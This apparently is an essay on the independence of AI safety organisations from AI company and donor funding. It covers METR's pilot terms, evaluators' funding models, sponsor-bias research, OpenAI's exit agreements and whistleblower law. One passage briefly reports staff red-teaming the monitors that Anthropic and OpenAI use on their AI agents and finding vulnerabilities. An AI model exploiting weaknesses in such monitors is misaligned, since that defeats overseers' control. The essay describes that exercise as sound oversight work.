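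Hitzig cites Facebook as a precedent. The company once promised users control of their data and a vote on changes to its policies. It later dropped the votes, and US regulators found that some changes it had advertised as improving privacy had made private information public. Hitzig blames gradual pressure from a business that profited from engagement, which could produce this outcome without anyone at Facebook planning it from the start.

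This is a forecast about incentives, and most of the evidence for it is public, so readers needn't rely on Hitzig's word. But Facebook is only one company, and Hitzig presumably chose it because it went badly. She also cites reports that OpenAI was already trying to increase daily users, probably by making ChatGPT more flattering. If so, it was doing this before it had any advertising revenue. That weakens the case against advertising in particular, since a company funded by subscriptions also wants people to keep coming back. Advertising could still make things worse, because it gives the company a reason to keep people who will never pay using the product for longer.

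Altman's change of mind about advertising helps Hitzig's case. Tangermann's *Another OpenAI Researcher Just Quit in Disgust* reports that OpenAI was losing billions of dollars a quarter and that Altman had called advertising a "last resort" about two years earlier. If a shortage of money could lead OpenAI to introduce advertisements, it could also lead the company to relax its rules about them.

OpenAI does not seem to have answered Hitzig directly. Its published promises come closest to a reply, but they don't settle her objection, because she predicted that OpenAI would keep them at first. Her prediction can't be fairly tested until the company depends on the revenue. The Decoder expected a stock market listing to increase the pressure for quick growth.

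Hitzig's objection is therefore mainly to the terms on which OpenAI takes advertisers' money, and she proposed three other arrangements:

- Businesses that use AI for valuable work would pay a surcharge, which would fund free or cheap access for everyone else. American telephone companies already pay into a fund like this for rural and poorer customers.
- OpenAI could keep the advertisements but give a board of independent experts and users' representatives binding power over how it uses conversations to target them.
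- A trust or cooperative could control users' data, with a legal duty to act in their interests. Members of MIDATA, a Swiss cooperative, decide case by case whether researchers may see their health records.

Only the surcharge would remove the need for advertising, but it would have to be large. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, and if serving each of them cost just $1 a month, the bill would be $9.6 billion a year. A company that added this to its business prices would lose customers to rivals that didn't. The telephone fund avoids that problem because the law makes every carrier contribute, so an AI surcharge would probably need a law too.

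The board is more practical, since OpenAI could set one up alone. Hitzig admits that a similar body at Meta has drawn criticism for achieving too little. Meta's board rules on which posts the company may remove, and its decisions rarely cost Meta much. A board that could stop OpenAI from using conversations to sell advertising would directly limit its income, so OpenAI would have a strong reason not to create one, or to keep its powers narrow. The cooperative faces the same difficulty and would also have to work for hundreds of millions of people who may not want to vote on data policy.

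## The case for taking the money, and whether safeguards protect independence

Organisations that depend on AI companies or on a few large donors seldom defend the arrangement in one place. Their scattered remarks add up to a case with four premises:

1. Studying and restraining AI takes money and access that only the companies and a few donors can supply.
2. If careful organisations refuse, the work goes undone or falls to less careful people.
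3. A partner can change a company from within.
4. Safeguards, such as a right to publish without the company's approval, keep the partner's judgement free.

Someone who accepts all four premises will think that refusing the money gives up a real chance to reduce the danger and achieves little beyond avoiding complicity. But the case fails if the last premise is false. A company that can influence its evaluator gets credit for passing a test that wasn't properly conducted, which could be worse than no test.

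### What refusing would cost

METR's fundraising suggests that an evaluator can do without AI companies' money. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) estimated that each of its main lines of work could use about $5 million in 2026. METR then raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, according to an August 2026 entry in its *Updates*. Few groups are as well known, though, and many that avoid the companies' money rely heavily on one or two donors. Epoch AI received about $26 million from Coefficient Giving in 2026, going by the grants in Epoch AI's *Funders*. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* raises the concern that philanthropic support for this work is "unpredictable and insufficient".

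Access to unreleased models is harder to replace than funding, because no donor can buy it. For the pilot behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw reasoning that the models write before answering. The companies also shared non-public information about how they used and monitored AI internally.

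Objectors can accept that only the companies have these things and still see that as the problem, because a company that grants access can also withdraw it. A reader of METR's summary commented, "The evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation." That may be less true now, because a company that has publicly asked for outside evaluators will find it awkward to remove them. By September 2026 several AI companies had publicly called for outside evaluators to work inside them, which *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (AI Evaluator Forum, 2026) welcomed.

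If METR stopped, a government inspector would probably not take its place, at least in the United States. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reported that the White House preferred the industry to police itself. The alternatives included commercial evaluators such as the defence contractor Booz Allen, Elon Musk's suggestion that American and Chinese laboratories review each other's models, and a former Trump adviser's idea of calling in the programmer John Carmack. Some of these might work well, but METR's supporters would understandably rather it continued.

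The objectors reply, as they did about Project Maven, that somebody else's willingness to do a thing doesn't make it right. They can add that every organisation thinks of itself as the careful one. A more practical worry is that a respected private evaluator makes a law less likely, because politicians can point to it and say that someone is already checking. Voluntary checks have not caught up with those in other industries, and Brundage (2026) argues that AI systems get less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, company accounts or food supply chains.

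I don't know of any bill that failed because METR existed. METR's president, Chris Painter, gave the US Senate written testimony about AI agent incidents in September 2026.

 Legislators are likely to write better rules with that kind of evidence than without it.

The case for influence from within is stronger for METR than for most partners. In September 2023 it described a type of policy that ties a company's safeguards to its models' demonstrated capabilities, and METR reports that many AI developers have since adopted policies based on the idea. In 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks attacking the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents. Later that year a METR employee and a Redwood employee did the same at OpenAI. Both exercises found new vulnerabilities, according to METR, and an outsider could hardly have discovered them.

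But a company has its own reasons to want its security holes found, and it can rewrite a voluntary policy that becomes inconvenient. Objectors want to see a partner get a company to do something that loses it money or time. Access Now left the Partnership on AI because it saw no such change, and Open Philanthropy never showed publicly what its 2017 grant to OpenAI had achieved. Objectors also point out that a company can influence its partners.

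### METR's rules and what they leave out

METR refuses money from AI companies and their employees. Its conflict-of-interest policy also commits it to reducing conflicts where possible and, in its reports on companies, disclosing any that remain. With $71 million in new commitments, it could presumably pay for the tokens that companies now give it, but not for access to unreleased models.

METR's principles for working with companies also affect what its staff can say. In February 2026 METR published parts of its confidentiality policy, which allows staff to comment on AI companies only when public information supports the comment. Staff may say, for example, that a company's safety policy lacks something METR recommends, but outside official communications they should avoid sweeping remarks, such as that no company is close to a particular ability.

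The rule makes sense, because a sweeping remark from someone who has tested a secret model could give the secret away. It also means some of the people who know most about these companies can't freely give their overall opinion of them. An employee who thought METR had gone easy on a company would struggle to prove it in public without revealing something the company had shared in confidence.

The terms of the 2026 pilot divided control between METR and the four companies:

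- A company could withdraw, without METR telling anyone, at any time before it approved the release of its non-public information.
- A company could remove or anonymise any non-public information about itself.
- METR told readers about a removal only if it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk.
- METR wrote the public report. The companies saw a draft a week before publication and could comment, but had no right to approve it.

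The last term was an improvement because some companies could previously review and approve METR's evaluation reports. METR also said that, except where noted, none of the removed material was important to its conclusions. Readers have to take its word for that, though METR has more reason than most to protect its reputation for accuracy.

METR stands by its conclusions, but it wrote in a footnote that its work "relies on developing and maintaining strong working relationships with companies", and that this affected the pilot's design and smaller decisions along the way. It gave the silent exit as an example. It also set a fairly high bar for contesting removals, tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, and sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant.

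This is better evidence of self-censorship than anything in the disputes over OpenAI's board seat or the Partnership on AI, because it comes from the organisation itself. The self-censorship is fairly mild, though. Any careful editor would cut a weak claim that didn't matter much, although a reader can't tell whether METR was as strict with weak claims that flattered a company. Avoiding comparisons between companies seems a bigger loss, because legislators and customers would want to know which company is the least careful, and that company would have a reason to improve if everyone knew.

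Letting companies withdraw silently could do the most damage. Suppose five companies join a future assessment and the one with the worst safeguards drops out after seeing its private report. METR's published account of the other four would be accurate but would make the industry look safer than it is. Nothing suggests that this happened in 2026, but the arrangement is designed to keep such a withdrawal secret. METR wrote that the pilot was not meant to provide robust accountability and that later assessments should have clearer standards for disclosure.

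In September 2026 more than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter on what those standards should be. One was Page Hedley, the former OpenAI adviser who had also signed the letter to the attorneys general. The signatories want companies to remove material only temporarily, and only to protect trade secrets, customers' data, privacy, security or public safety. METR's pilot allowed much wider removals. The signatories also want evaluators to have the same access as a company's own senior risk staff, and funding that continues even if their findings are unflattering.

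Rules about payment do little to address personal ties. Curi reports that some White House officials and AI executives think the existing safety groups are too close to the companies. One of the lead outside investigators of OpenAI's Hugging Face breach is married to Paul Christiano, who recently joined the board of OpenAI's foundation, and an Anthropic employee recently left to work at METR. A METR spokesperson said that Christiano joined the board after the investigation had ended. That is relevant, but it would be more reassuring to know when OpenAI first raised the appointment. Companies and safety officials also argue that the field has always been small, and that people who have worked at AI companies are well placed to test their models. Both points are true, and both are reasons to disclose such ties.

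METR also does more work on the companies that give it access. Of the eight single-company reviews and tests it lists for 2026, six concern Anthropic and two concern OpenAI. Anthropic may be more open than its competitors, which would be to its credit. But this imbalance also means that METR has the most to lose from a quarrel with Anthropic.

### Organisations that take the companies' money

Apollo Research, another evaluator, takes nearly the opposite approach to METR. Its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) explains that Apollo generally asks the companies it works for to pay a fair market price, as clients do in more established industries. Apollo refuses pay that depends on the outcome, and it takes no other grants or investments from organisations it evaluates or expects to evaluate. Anyone with a financial interest in a company stays out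 of that company's evaluation.

This argument has some merit, because a price in a contract is a limited obligation, whereas a favour such as free tokens can leave a vaguer sense of debt. The weakness is that although Apollo's fee for one evaluation doesn't depend on what it finds, its chance of a second contract might. Financial auditors have the same problem, and American law only partly addresses it. A listed company pays its own auditor, but the law requires it to have one, and independent members of its board make the choice. AI companies in the United States usually don't have to use an evaluator at all.

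The Youth AI Safety Institute, which Common Sense Media launched in May 2026, tests AI products that children use and publishes the results. It takes money from companies whose products it may judge. Its funders include Anthropic, the OpenAI Foundation and Pinterest, as well as several financiers and the Walton Family Foundation. In its launch announcement, Common Sense Media (2026) promised two main safeguards: "complete editorial independence over published results" and a board of advisers that excludes current employees and affiliates of funders and partner organisations.

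These safeguards deal with open interference. A funder has no right to change a rating, and nobody on its payroll is an adviser. But a funder that dislikes a rating could still stop giving. Common Sense Media announced no limit on how much of its budget could come from AI companies, and didn't publish the size of each gift.

Common Sense Media compares the institute to the organisations that crash-test cars. In the United States, those ratings come from a federal agency and an organisation that car insurers fund. Insurers lose money when cars are dangerous, so they have a reason to want strict tests, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI have a reason to want good marks, even if they also want children to be safe. The comparison would be closer if insurers or schools funded the institute instead.

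The Youth AI Safety Institute has since rated the AI features in Google Search "Unacceptable Risk". That shows it is willing to be harsh, but Google was not among the funders named at the launch. Common Sense Media had found risks to teenagers in ChatGPT and Claude before it opened the institute. A better test will be how the institute rates those two products now, and whether their makers keep paying after a bad result.

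OpenAI made a similar promise in November 2026, when it committed $2 million to a research network that studies AI and children. The teams keep control of their conclusions and of publishing negative or inconclusive findings, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI pledges $2 million for research on AI and child safety* (2026). OpenAI specified in *Supporting research on AI and children's safety* that its money would support tools for measuring risks and opportunities. That work is useful, but it shows how a funder can influence which questions researchers study while leaving them free to reach their own conclusions.

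### What research on sponsors has found

Researchers have tested the effect of sponsors most thoroughly in medicine. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin, Mintzes and colleagues, 2017) reviewed 75 papers comparing company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with studies that had other sponsors. In the table below, a risk ratio of 1 would mean that an outcome was equally common in both kinds of study, and 1.27 means that it was 27% more common in company-sponsored studies.

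| Outcome | Papers | Risk ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results on effectiveness favour the sponsor's product | 25 | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 |
| Overall conclusions favour the sponsor's product | 29 | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 |
| Results on harms favour the sponsor's product | 4 | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 |
| Conclusions agree with the study's own results | 6 | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 |

If 50 in 100 independent studies found that a drug worked, a ratio of 1.27 would mean that about 64 in 100 sponsored studies did. The interval for harms is so wide that we can learn almost nothing from it. Lundh and colleagues rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for effectiveness and low for conclusions.

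The sponsored studies did about as well as the others on standard checks, such as whether researchers assigned patients at random, and better on blinding, which means keeping people from knowing who got which treatment. So the difference must come from something those checks miss. A company might compare its drug with a weak rival. It might also pay only for trials of drugs that already look promising, which would produce more good results without any bias. But funding promising drugs doesn't explain the last row of the table, because a promising drug gives nobody a reason to write conclusions that go beyond the results.

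Studies of the technology industry have mostly measured how much research companies fund and how much attention it gets. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) reports that industry funded less than 2% of AI papers in 2015 and more than 11% in 2020. These papers receive more citations than others and cite a narrower, more recent range of work. This does not show that their findings are wrong, or even that they favour the funder. Nobody seems to have compared the findings of company-funded and independent AI evaluations the way Lundh and colleagues compared drug studies.

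The closest study concerns social media, where researchers often need data that only the companies hold. In *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026) checked 295 papers in leading journals for authors who had recently worked for, worked with or taken money from Meta, Google, Microsoft or X. They found such ties in 49% of the papers, but a reader could have spotted a tie from the paper itself in only 20%. Of the 227 papers whose authors declared no competing interests, 42% had one of these ties.

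Bak-Coleman and colleagues also found that papers with industry ties were unusually common in research on how people share misinformation and unusually rare in research on how the platforms themselves work. Research on sharing directs attention to users rather than to the product. The companies may have encouraged this focus on users, or researchers already interested in users may have found it easier to work with the companies. Bak-Coleman and colleagues say they cannot definitively show which.

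A funder can change the balance of a field without corrupting any single study. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) gives the example of tobacco companies, which promoted research on how asbestos causes lung cancer. Asbestos does cause lung cancer, and the scientists who studied it were doing valuable work, but their research still helped the tobacco companies by drawing attention to a cause other than smoking.

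### What carries over to AI safety

The main lesson from medicine is that sound methods don't guarantee an unbiased literature. An evaluator might run every test properly and still choose tests that a model is likely to pass, or describe a worrying result in calm language. METR's footnote about unflattering claims and comparisons concerns this kind of choice. The findings on social media also apply, because evaluators depend on AI companies for access much as researchers who study platforms depend on them for data.

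The size of the effect does not apply to AI safety organisations. Lundh and colleagues studied research in which the sponsor made the product being tested. Apollo's paid evaluations resemble that quite closely, and the Youth AI Safety Institute's ratings of Claude or ChatGPT would resemble it somewhat. METR's donors mostly don't make the models it tests, so the 27% figure can't be used to measure bias in its reports.

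The direction of any bias is also less certain than in drug research. A drug company nearly always wants evidence that its drug works. An AI company wants evidence that its model is safe, but may also welcome evidence that it is powerful, as OpenAI did when it announced o3's score on FrontierMath. A donor who fears AI could reward alarming findings. An evaluator supported by both might feel pressure in both directions, and there is no reason to expect the two to cancel out.

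Medicine also has enough studies for researchers to detect a pattern. AI safety has only a handful of evaluators, and each may be the only outsider to test a given model, so nobody can calculate a ratio like the ones above. The signatories of the AI Evaluator Forum's letter want companies to bring in several evaluators and let them publish their disagreements. If evaluators with different funding tested the same models with the same access for a few years, researchers could check whether those with closer ties reached more favourable conclusions.

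### What each safeguard prevents

| Safeguard | What it can prevent | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Readers and contributors mistake a tied organisation for an independent one | The tie can still affect judgement |
| Cap on one funder's share | A single funder can close the organisation by leaving | Several funders may want the same thing |
| Pooled fund | A company rewards or punishes a particular evaluator | Whoever runs the fund chooses the evaluators |
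| Editorial control | A funder changes or blocks a conclusion | Funders still influence topics, and staff may hold back |
| Access guaranteed by law | A company shuts out an evaluator that criticised it | Someone still has to pay, and to decide who qualifies |

Disclosure takes little effort, so there is little excuse for omitting it. But the social media papers show how badly it can work when authors are left to report their own ties. An organisation that publishes its contracts, or at least the terms that affect what it can publish, tells readers much more than one that only lists its donors. METR's account of its pilot is a good model.

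A cap on each donor's share of income protects an organisation from losing all its funding at once. METR once used a version of this, and was open to gifts from AI companies' employees as long as those gifts made up less than half its funding, but it now takes none. If every organisation limited Coefficient to 20% of its income and other donors gave no more than they do now, Coefficient could give only about $210 million in 2026 instead of $1 billion. By Manifund's figures, the field's income would fall 43%, to about $1.06 billion. A cap makes more sense for an evaluator that many donors want to support than for a new group with one willing funder.

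If AI companies pool their payments, no company directly pays the evaluator that examines it. Under the plan in Tech Policy Press, the companies would pay into a common AI Assessment Fund, and the Frontier Model Forum would bring the founding members together. But the Forum belongs to the companies. If it also chose the evaluators, they would have to please the industry instead of one company, which would be an improvement but would not make them independent. An outside board could choose the evaluators instead, and the companies could commit their money for several years so that they couldn't stop paying after a bad report.

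Editorial control is the most important protection against direct pressure, and an evaluator should probably refuse any work that doesn't come with it. But as METR described, a right to publish doesn't protect material a company may remove, or stop staff from deciding that a criticism isn't worth the trouble.

Guaranteed access would probably help evaluators the most. METR has already given up the companies' money, but it still made concessions to keep their cooperation. If the law required companies to admit qualified evaluators, METR would not have to offer a silent exit or worry so much about good relations. A European code of practice already calls for AI companies to give outside evaluators appropriate access, but it doesn't define what counts as appropriate. In the United States, six companies have promised the White House to each hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 (Stan,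 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). The promise is voluntary, and the auditors' work has no deadline.

A law would create its own problems. Giving more outsiders deep access would increase the chance of a leak, and no law can make a company's engineers speak candidly to an evaluator they distrust. Someone would also have to decide which evaluators are qualified. If the government decided, it might pass over METR for a contractor that wants government business, given what some White House officials think of the existing safety groups. An independent licensing body with published criteria would reduce that risk, provided that neither the companies nor the government could remove its members for licensing a critic.

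## Whether insiders should object in public, and how organisations answer

An insider who thinks the organisation has taken the wrong money or the wrong partner can complain to its leaders, leave quietly or object in public. People in AI safety disagree about when going public is right, and many who think it is right still don't do it.

### The case for going public

Leaders choose funders and partners, so an internal complaint about one usually goes to the people who chose it. Only the board is above them, and the funder may sit on it, as Holden Karnofsky did at OpenAI. Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, complained that confidentiality agreements let them raise concerns only with "the very companies that may be failing to address these issues". William Saunders wrote that "trust is a poor way to relate to any corporation"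 in *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*.

A private complaint to the chief executive also tells people outside the organisation nothing, including donors deciding whether to renew a gift and graduates considering a job. Some of the former OpenAI employees who backed Elon Musk's lawsuit had turned down other offers because they believed in nonprofit control. They would presumably have wanted to hear from anyone inside who doubted that it would last.

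A published complaint also stays available after the people involved have moved on. Anyone can still read Ben Hoffman's 2017 posts about Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI and see where he was right and where he miscalculated. If he had made the same argument by email, it would probably have been lost when the recipient changed jobs.

### The case for discretion

Colleagues speak frankly in meetings partly because they don't expect to read their words in a newspaper. After one leak, leaders may tell staff less, leaving fewer people able to object to the next bad decision. Mowshowitz harshly criticises OpenAI's conduct in *OpenAI #15*, but thinks it "totally reasonable" to expect employees not to reveal a company's embarrassing internal matters without permission.

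An organisation may also be unable to defend itself. If a former employee writes that a grant came with improper conditions, the facts that would disprove this may be in a confidential contract or personnel file, and readers will take the organisation's silence as an admission. But leaders can also misuse confidentiality as an excuse. Epoch AI's contract with OpenAI let it tell its mathematicians more than it told them.

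Public objections can also harm a small field. Some White House officials already think AI safety groups are too close to the companies, and a former insider's letter attacking an evaluator's funding would give them another reason to prefer a defence contractor. Objectors can't choose who uses their words, either. The twelve former employees who tried to file a brief against OpenAI's restructuring were helping Musk, who ran a competing AI company.

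The argument that public objections harm the field is the weakest of these, because almost any embarrassing fact could be called harmful, and the people judging the harm tend to be friends of the organisation. Confidentiality is a better reason for restraint, though it is more a reason not to publish certain details than a reason not to object at all.

### When each side accepts the other course

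Hilton and colleagues accept that staff should first raise a concern through an internal process, provided that the process is anonymous and reaches the board, regulators and a qualified independent organisation. Until a company has such a process, they want its staff to be free to go public.

Saunders illustrates this with an invented employee called Eve. In one example, company policy gives managers 30 days to respond to a report. Eve hears nothing in that time, so she talks to a reporter, revealing as little confidential information as possible. Saunders approves of her doing so, but does not approve in another example, where Eve ignores a working process and posts a rant that includes technical secrets.

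People who lean towards discretion also accept public criticism under some conditions, though they seldom write them down. Mowshowitz praised a current OpenAI employee for criticising the company over something that was already public. Others, including Peter Hurford in the dispute over Simon Knutsson's essay, want the people accused to have a chance to reply first.

An objection to a publicly announced grant or contract can easily meet all these conditions. Secret funders or terms are harder, because an insider can't explain the objection without revealing confidential information. An independent body that could examine the contract in confidence would help, but Hilton and colleagues designed theirs for the risks of AI systems, so a nonprofit's former employee would still have no obvious place to take a complaint about a donor.

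### What keeps former insiders quiet

Employees of AI companies usually receive shares that vest, or become theirs, in stages over several years. Anyone who resigns loses the unvested shares, as Jacob Coxon did on leaving Anthropic. A company whose shares don't trade publicly can also keep some influence over former staff, because it decides who may sell vested shares and when. Beth Barnes, who worked at OpenAI before founding the evaluator METR, recalled that chances to sell were intermittent, and that OpenAI wouldn't let her donate her shares or give them to a colleague.

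Barnes had signed OpenAI's non-disparagement agreement. She assumed that it didn't cover reasonable, factual criticism, and couldn't recall the threat of a financial penalty ever affecting her decisions. But she wanted AI companies to trust her with confidential information, so she wanted a reputation for keeping agreements. In her experience, three other pressures do more to keep safety researchers quiet:

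- Confidentiality agreements cover anything a critic saw inside the company, whether or not there is a separate promise not to disparage it.
- Companies have informal power. They can become less keen on joint research, for instance, or make life harder for a critic's colleagues.
- Many researchers would like people to see them as neutral experts and worry about looking like campaigners.

This is one person's account, but Barnes has been on both sides of the relationship. If she is right, a company that cancels its non-disparagement agreements removes only a small part of the pressure.

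Staff at nonprofits rarely have shares to lose, but most of their likely next employers depend on the same few funders. Suspecting that a future grant application, or a future employer's, might suffer can be enough to deter someone from publicly objecting to Coefficient Giving's influence, even if the funder never punishes anyone.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

OpenAI went further than most employers by putting vested shares at risk. A separation letter told departing employees that they had to sign a release of claims within 60 days "in order to retain such Units", according to a Vox passage that Hasnain quotes. The release's non-disparagement clause barred those who signed from ever criticising OpenAI, and even admitting that the agreement existed would break it, as Vox reported in a passage reproduced in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*. Outsiders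 therefore could not tell whether a former employee who said nothing was content or bound by contract.

Vox revealed the agreements in May 2024, days after the two leaders of OpenAI's team on long-term AI risks announced they were leaving. Mowshowitz credits Daniel Kokotajlo, a former researcher in OpenAI's governance division, with exposing the threat to people's shares. Sam Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares and that the provision should never have existed. He added, "i did not know this was happening and i should have".

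Vox then obtained company documents, signed by senior executives including Altman, that used former employees' shares as leverage against them, Gizmodo reported. The signature makes Altman's denial harder to believe but doesn't prove that he knew about the terms, because chief executives sign many documents without reading them closely. Todor Markov, one of the twelve former employees, later told the court that Altman had "directly lied to employees" about how much he knew, according to Fortune.

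Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that the company had noticed it about a month earlier. OpenAI may have been working on a fix during that month, but it had used the provision for about five years and changed it within days of the press coverage.

On 23 May OpenAI wrote to former employees. The message, which CNBC described in a report carried by NBC Los Angeles, contained several concessions:

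- OpenAI had not cancelled anyone's vested shares and would not do so, whether or not the person had signed.
- It would not enforce non-disparagement clauses, or clauses against recruiting its staff.
- It would take non-disparagement out of its standard exit documents.
- It would release former employees from existing promises unless the promise was mutual, meaning that OpenAI had also agreed not to criticise them.

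Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that OpenAI had released only "a majority" of past employees, because of the exception for mutual promises. Barnes also noticed that the legal force of her own release was unclear, because OpenAI sent it in an informal email and her agreement allowed changes only through a document signed by both sides.

The confidentiality agreements stayed in place. In July 2024 whistleblowers asked the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to investigate whether those agreements discouraged staff from talking to regulators, according to ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*. Senator Chuck Grassley (2024) wrote to Altman about the same complaint on 1 August.

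### The right to warn

Hilton and colleagues published their letter on 4 June 2024, less than two weeks after OpenAI's message. Eleven of the thirteen signatories were current or former OpenAI employees, and the other two had links to Google DeepMind. All four current OpenAI employees signed anonymously. They asked AI companies to accept four principles:

1. No agreement may forbid criticism about risks, and the company will not retaliate by withholding vested benefits.
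2. Current and former staff can report concerns anonymously to the board, to regulators and to an independent organisation.
3. Staff may also raise concerns in public, as long as they protect trade secrets.
4. The company will not punish people who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed.

Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* (2024) found the letter and the interviews around it short on detail. Kokotajlo's one specific complaint in the New York Times was that "some employees believed" Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 without proper testing, which Microsoft denied. Platformer accepted that confidentiality might explain the vagueness. That is fair to the signatories, but the public still has little to judge.

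OpenAI answered that "rigorous debate is crucial" and pointed to an anonymous hotline for staff. A hotline meets the second principle only if someone outside the company also receives the reports. As an example of a bad system, Saunders describes a phone line to a single board member who can identify callers and may suppress anything embarrassing.

California partly adopted the first two principles in SB 53, its 2025 law on the most capable AI models. An AI company may not use a contract to stop certain employees from telling the state's attorney general, federal authorities or their own managers about a catastrophic risk, according to the text published by Counsel Stack. A catastrophic risk is roughly a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Companies must also run an anonymous internal reporting process, update the whistleblower every month and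 report to directors at least quarterly, according to Tech Policy Press.

The protection is narrow. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that any employee may report a breach of the law itself, but staff who report a catastrophic risk that breaks no law are protected only if their work involves assessing or managing critical safety incidents. The San Francisco Public Press reported that early drafts covered more people, including contractors. The law gives nobody a right to tell the public, so companies still decide whether to follow the last two principles.

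A federal bill from Grassley would protect people who take warnings to Congress, the Justice Department or their own bosses. Someone fired for doing so could get the job back and receive double the lost pay. Grassley introduced the bill in May 2025, and it was still in committee in June 2026, according to Legisletter's *S. 1792*.

Neither measure would help someone objecting to a funder or partner much. Zoë Hitzig could not have called advertising in ChatGPT a catastrophic risk in this sense, and Caitlin Kalinowski would have struggled to show that a rushed Pentagon contract was one. SB 53 also applies to companies that build the most capable models, so it would not cover an evaluator's employee who thought a donor had too much influence.

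### How organisations answer

Organisations have answered public objections in six main ways, and often combine several of them.

| Answer | Example | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Admit and correct | OpenAI releases most former employees from non-disparagement agreements | Which leaders knew |
| Explain and keep the choice | The Effective Altruism Foundation defends its writing guidelines | Whether the grant influenced them |
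| Distance the organisation | OpenAI describes its president's political donations as personal | Whether he can keep the two roles apart |
| Change a rule | Epoch AI, having apologised, promises to tell future contributors who is paying | The terms of the original deal |
| Attack the critic | OpenAI notes that some objectors work at Anthropic | Whether the objection is right |
| Say nothing | Open Philanthropy tells Knutsson that it has nothing to add | Nearly everything |

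Standing by the choice is a reasonable answer if the objector is wrong, and it at least gives readers reasons to assess. Silence is harder to interpret because it may come from guilt, a lawyer's advice or a view that the complaint isn't worth the time. Attacks on a critic can contain useful information. For example, Markov's job at a competitor is a real conflict of interest, but it doesn't change what Altman told staff about nonprofit control in 2020.

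### OpenAI and Leading the Future

Leading the Future is a super PAC, an American political fund that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it doesn't coordinate with candidates. It has campaigned against state AI laws and politicians who sponsor them. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna have given it $25 million, about a third of its income to the end of June 2026. The founders of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz together gave another $50 million.

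At a meeting in May 2026, OpenAI employees pressed Chris Lehane, the head of global affairs, to clarify the company's relationship with the fund. One of them described the meeting as tense, according to Transformer's *OpenAI isn't being consistently candid about Leading the Future*. The press was also paying new attention to the donations. On 28 May Brockman said the money came from the couple personally, Gizmodo reported.

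OpenAI responded publicly on 1 June in *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026). The company said it had never given money to a super PAC, a candidate or a campaign, and would be open about it if that changed. It said the Brockmans had acted in a personal capacity, that OpenAI did not direct Leading the Future or "have visibility into their operations", and that no outside political group spoke for the company. It also criticised groups that use astroturfing, or faked grassroots support.

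Some staff were pleased. Jason Wolfe, who researches how to make AI systems behave as intended, said he was happy with the statement and disliked much of what he had heard about the fund. Another researcher, Shantanu Jain, said employees could now show the statement to congressional staff.

But OpenAI had left out Lehane's part in the fund's creation. He was among the people who advised on setting it up, and people in AI policy believe he picked Josh Vlasto, one of its two leaders. Neither OpenAI nor the fund denied this when Transformer asked. OpenAI says he was only consulted and has no current involvement. His earlier role doesn't contradict the statement, which describes the present, but employees had asked about the relationship, which includes its history.

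Transformer also obtained text messages from Nathan Leamer, who runs Build American AI, a nonprofit that Leading the Future funds. Leamer wrote that four entities funded his project and "OpenAI is just one of them", and later that "the corporate funders all have a say". OpenAI and Leading the Future both denied that OpenAI had given any money, and Leading the Future said its two leaders made all the decisions.

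Leamer may have been using companies' names as shorthand for the rich people who run them. That would clear OpenAI of secretly paying, but if Brockman has a say in the fund while he is OpenAI's president, calling his donation personal doesn't separate it very well from the company. Build American AI doesn't have to name its donors, so outsiders can't check whether OpenAI paid. The Tech Oversight Project, an outside advocacy group, accused OpenAI of "outright lies" about its role in creating the fund. The public evidence supports a charge of omitting important facts better than a charge of lying.

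The fund's positions then moved towards OpenAI's. OpenAI had supported an Illinois bill that would have shielded AI companies from liability. After its staff complained, it stopped supporting that bill and endorsed a stricter one, SB 315. Build American AI endorsed SB 315 shortly afterwards. This fits Leamer's remark that funders have a say, but the bill had already passed by then, so endorsing it carried little risk.

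By mid-July seven current employees, Wolfe among them, had given more than $215,000 to Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC created partly to oppose the network that Brockman backs. *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President* (Fearn, 2026) reports that one research engineer, Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, gave $200,000 of it. The seven employees' total is less than 1% of what the Brockmans gave. Sneha Revanur, who founded the AI policy nonprofit Encode, thought the donations suggested that OpenAI's staff felt able to "flatly oppose the actions of their leaders".

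The dispute partly supports the case for discretion, because employees complained internally, nobody resigned, and the company made a public commitment within weeks. But reporters were asking about the donations at the same time, so it is hard to say how much the meeting contributed to that commitment.

### The subpoenas

OpenAI treated Revanur's organisation, Encode, very differently. In 2025, while Musk was suing to stop OpenAI's restructuring, the company sent subpoenas, which are legal demands for documents, to at least seven nonprofits that had criticised it, according to NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025). Encode had three full-time employees. A sheriff's deputy served one of the subpoenas at the home of Encode's lawyer, Nathan Calvin, as he and his wife sat down to dinner.

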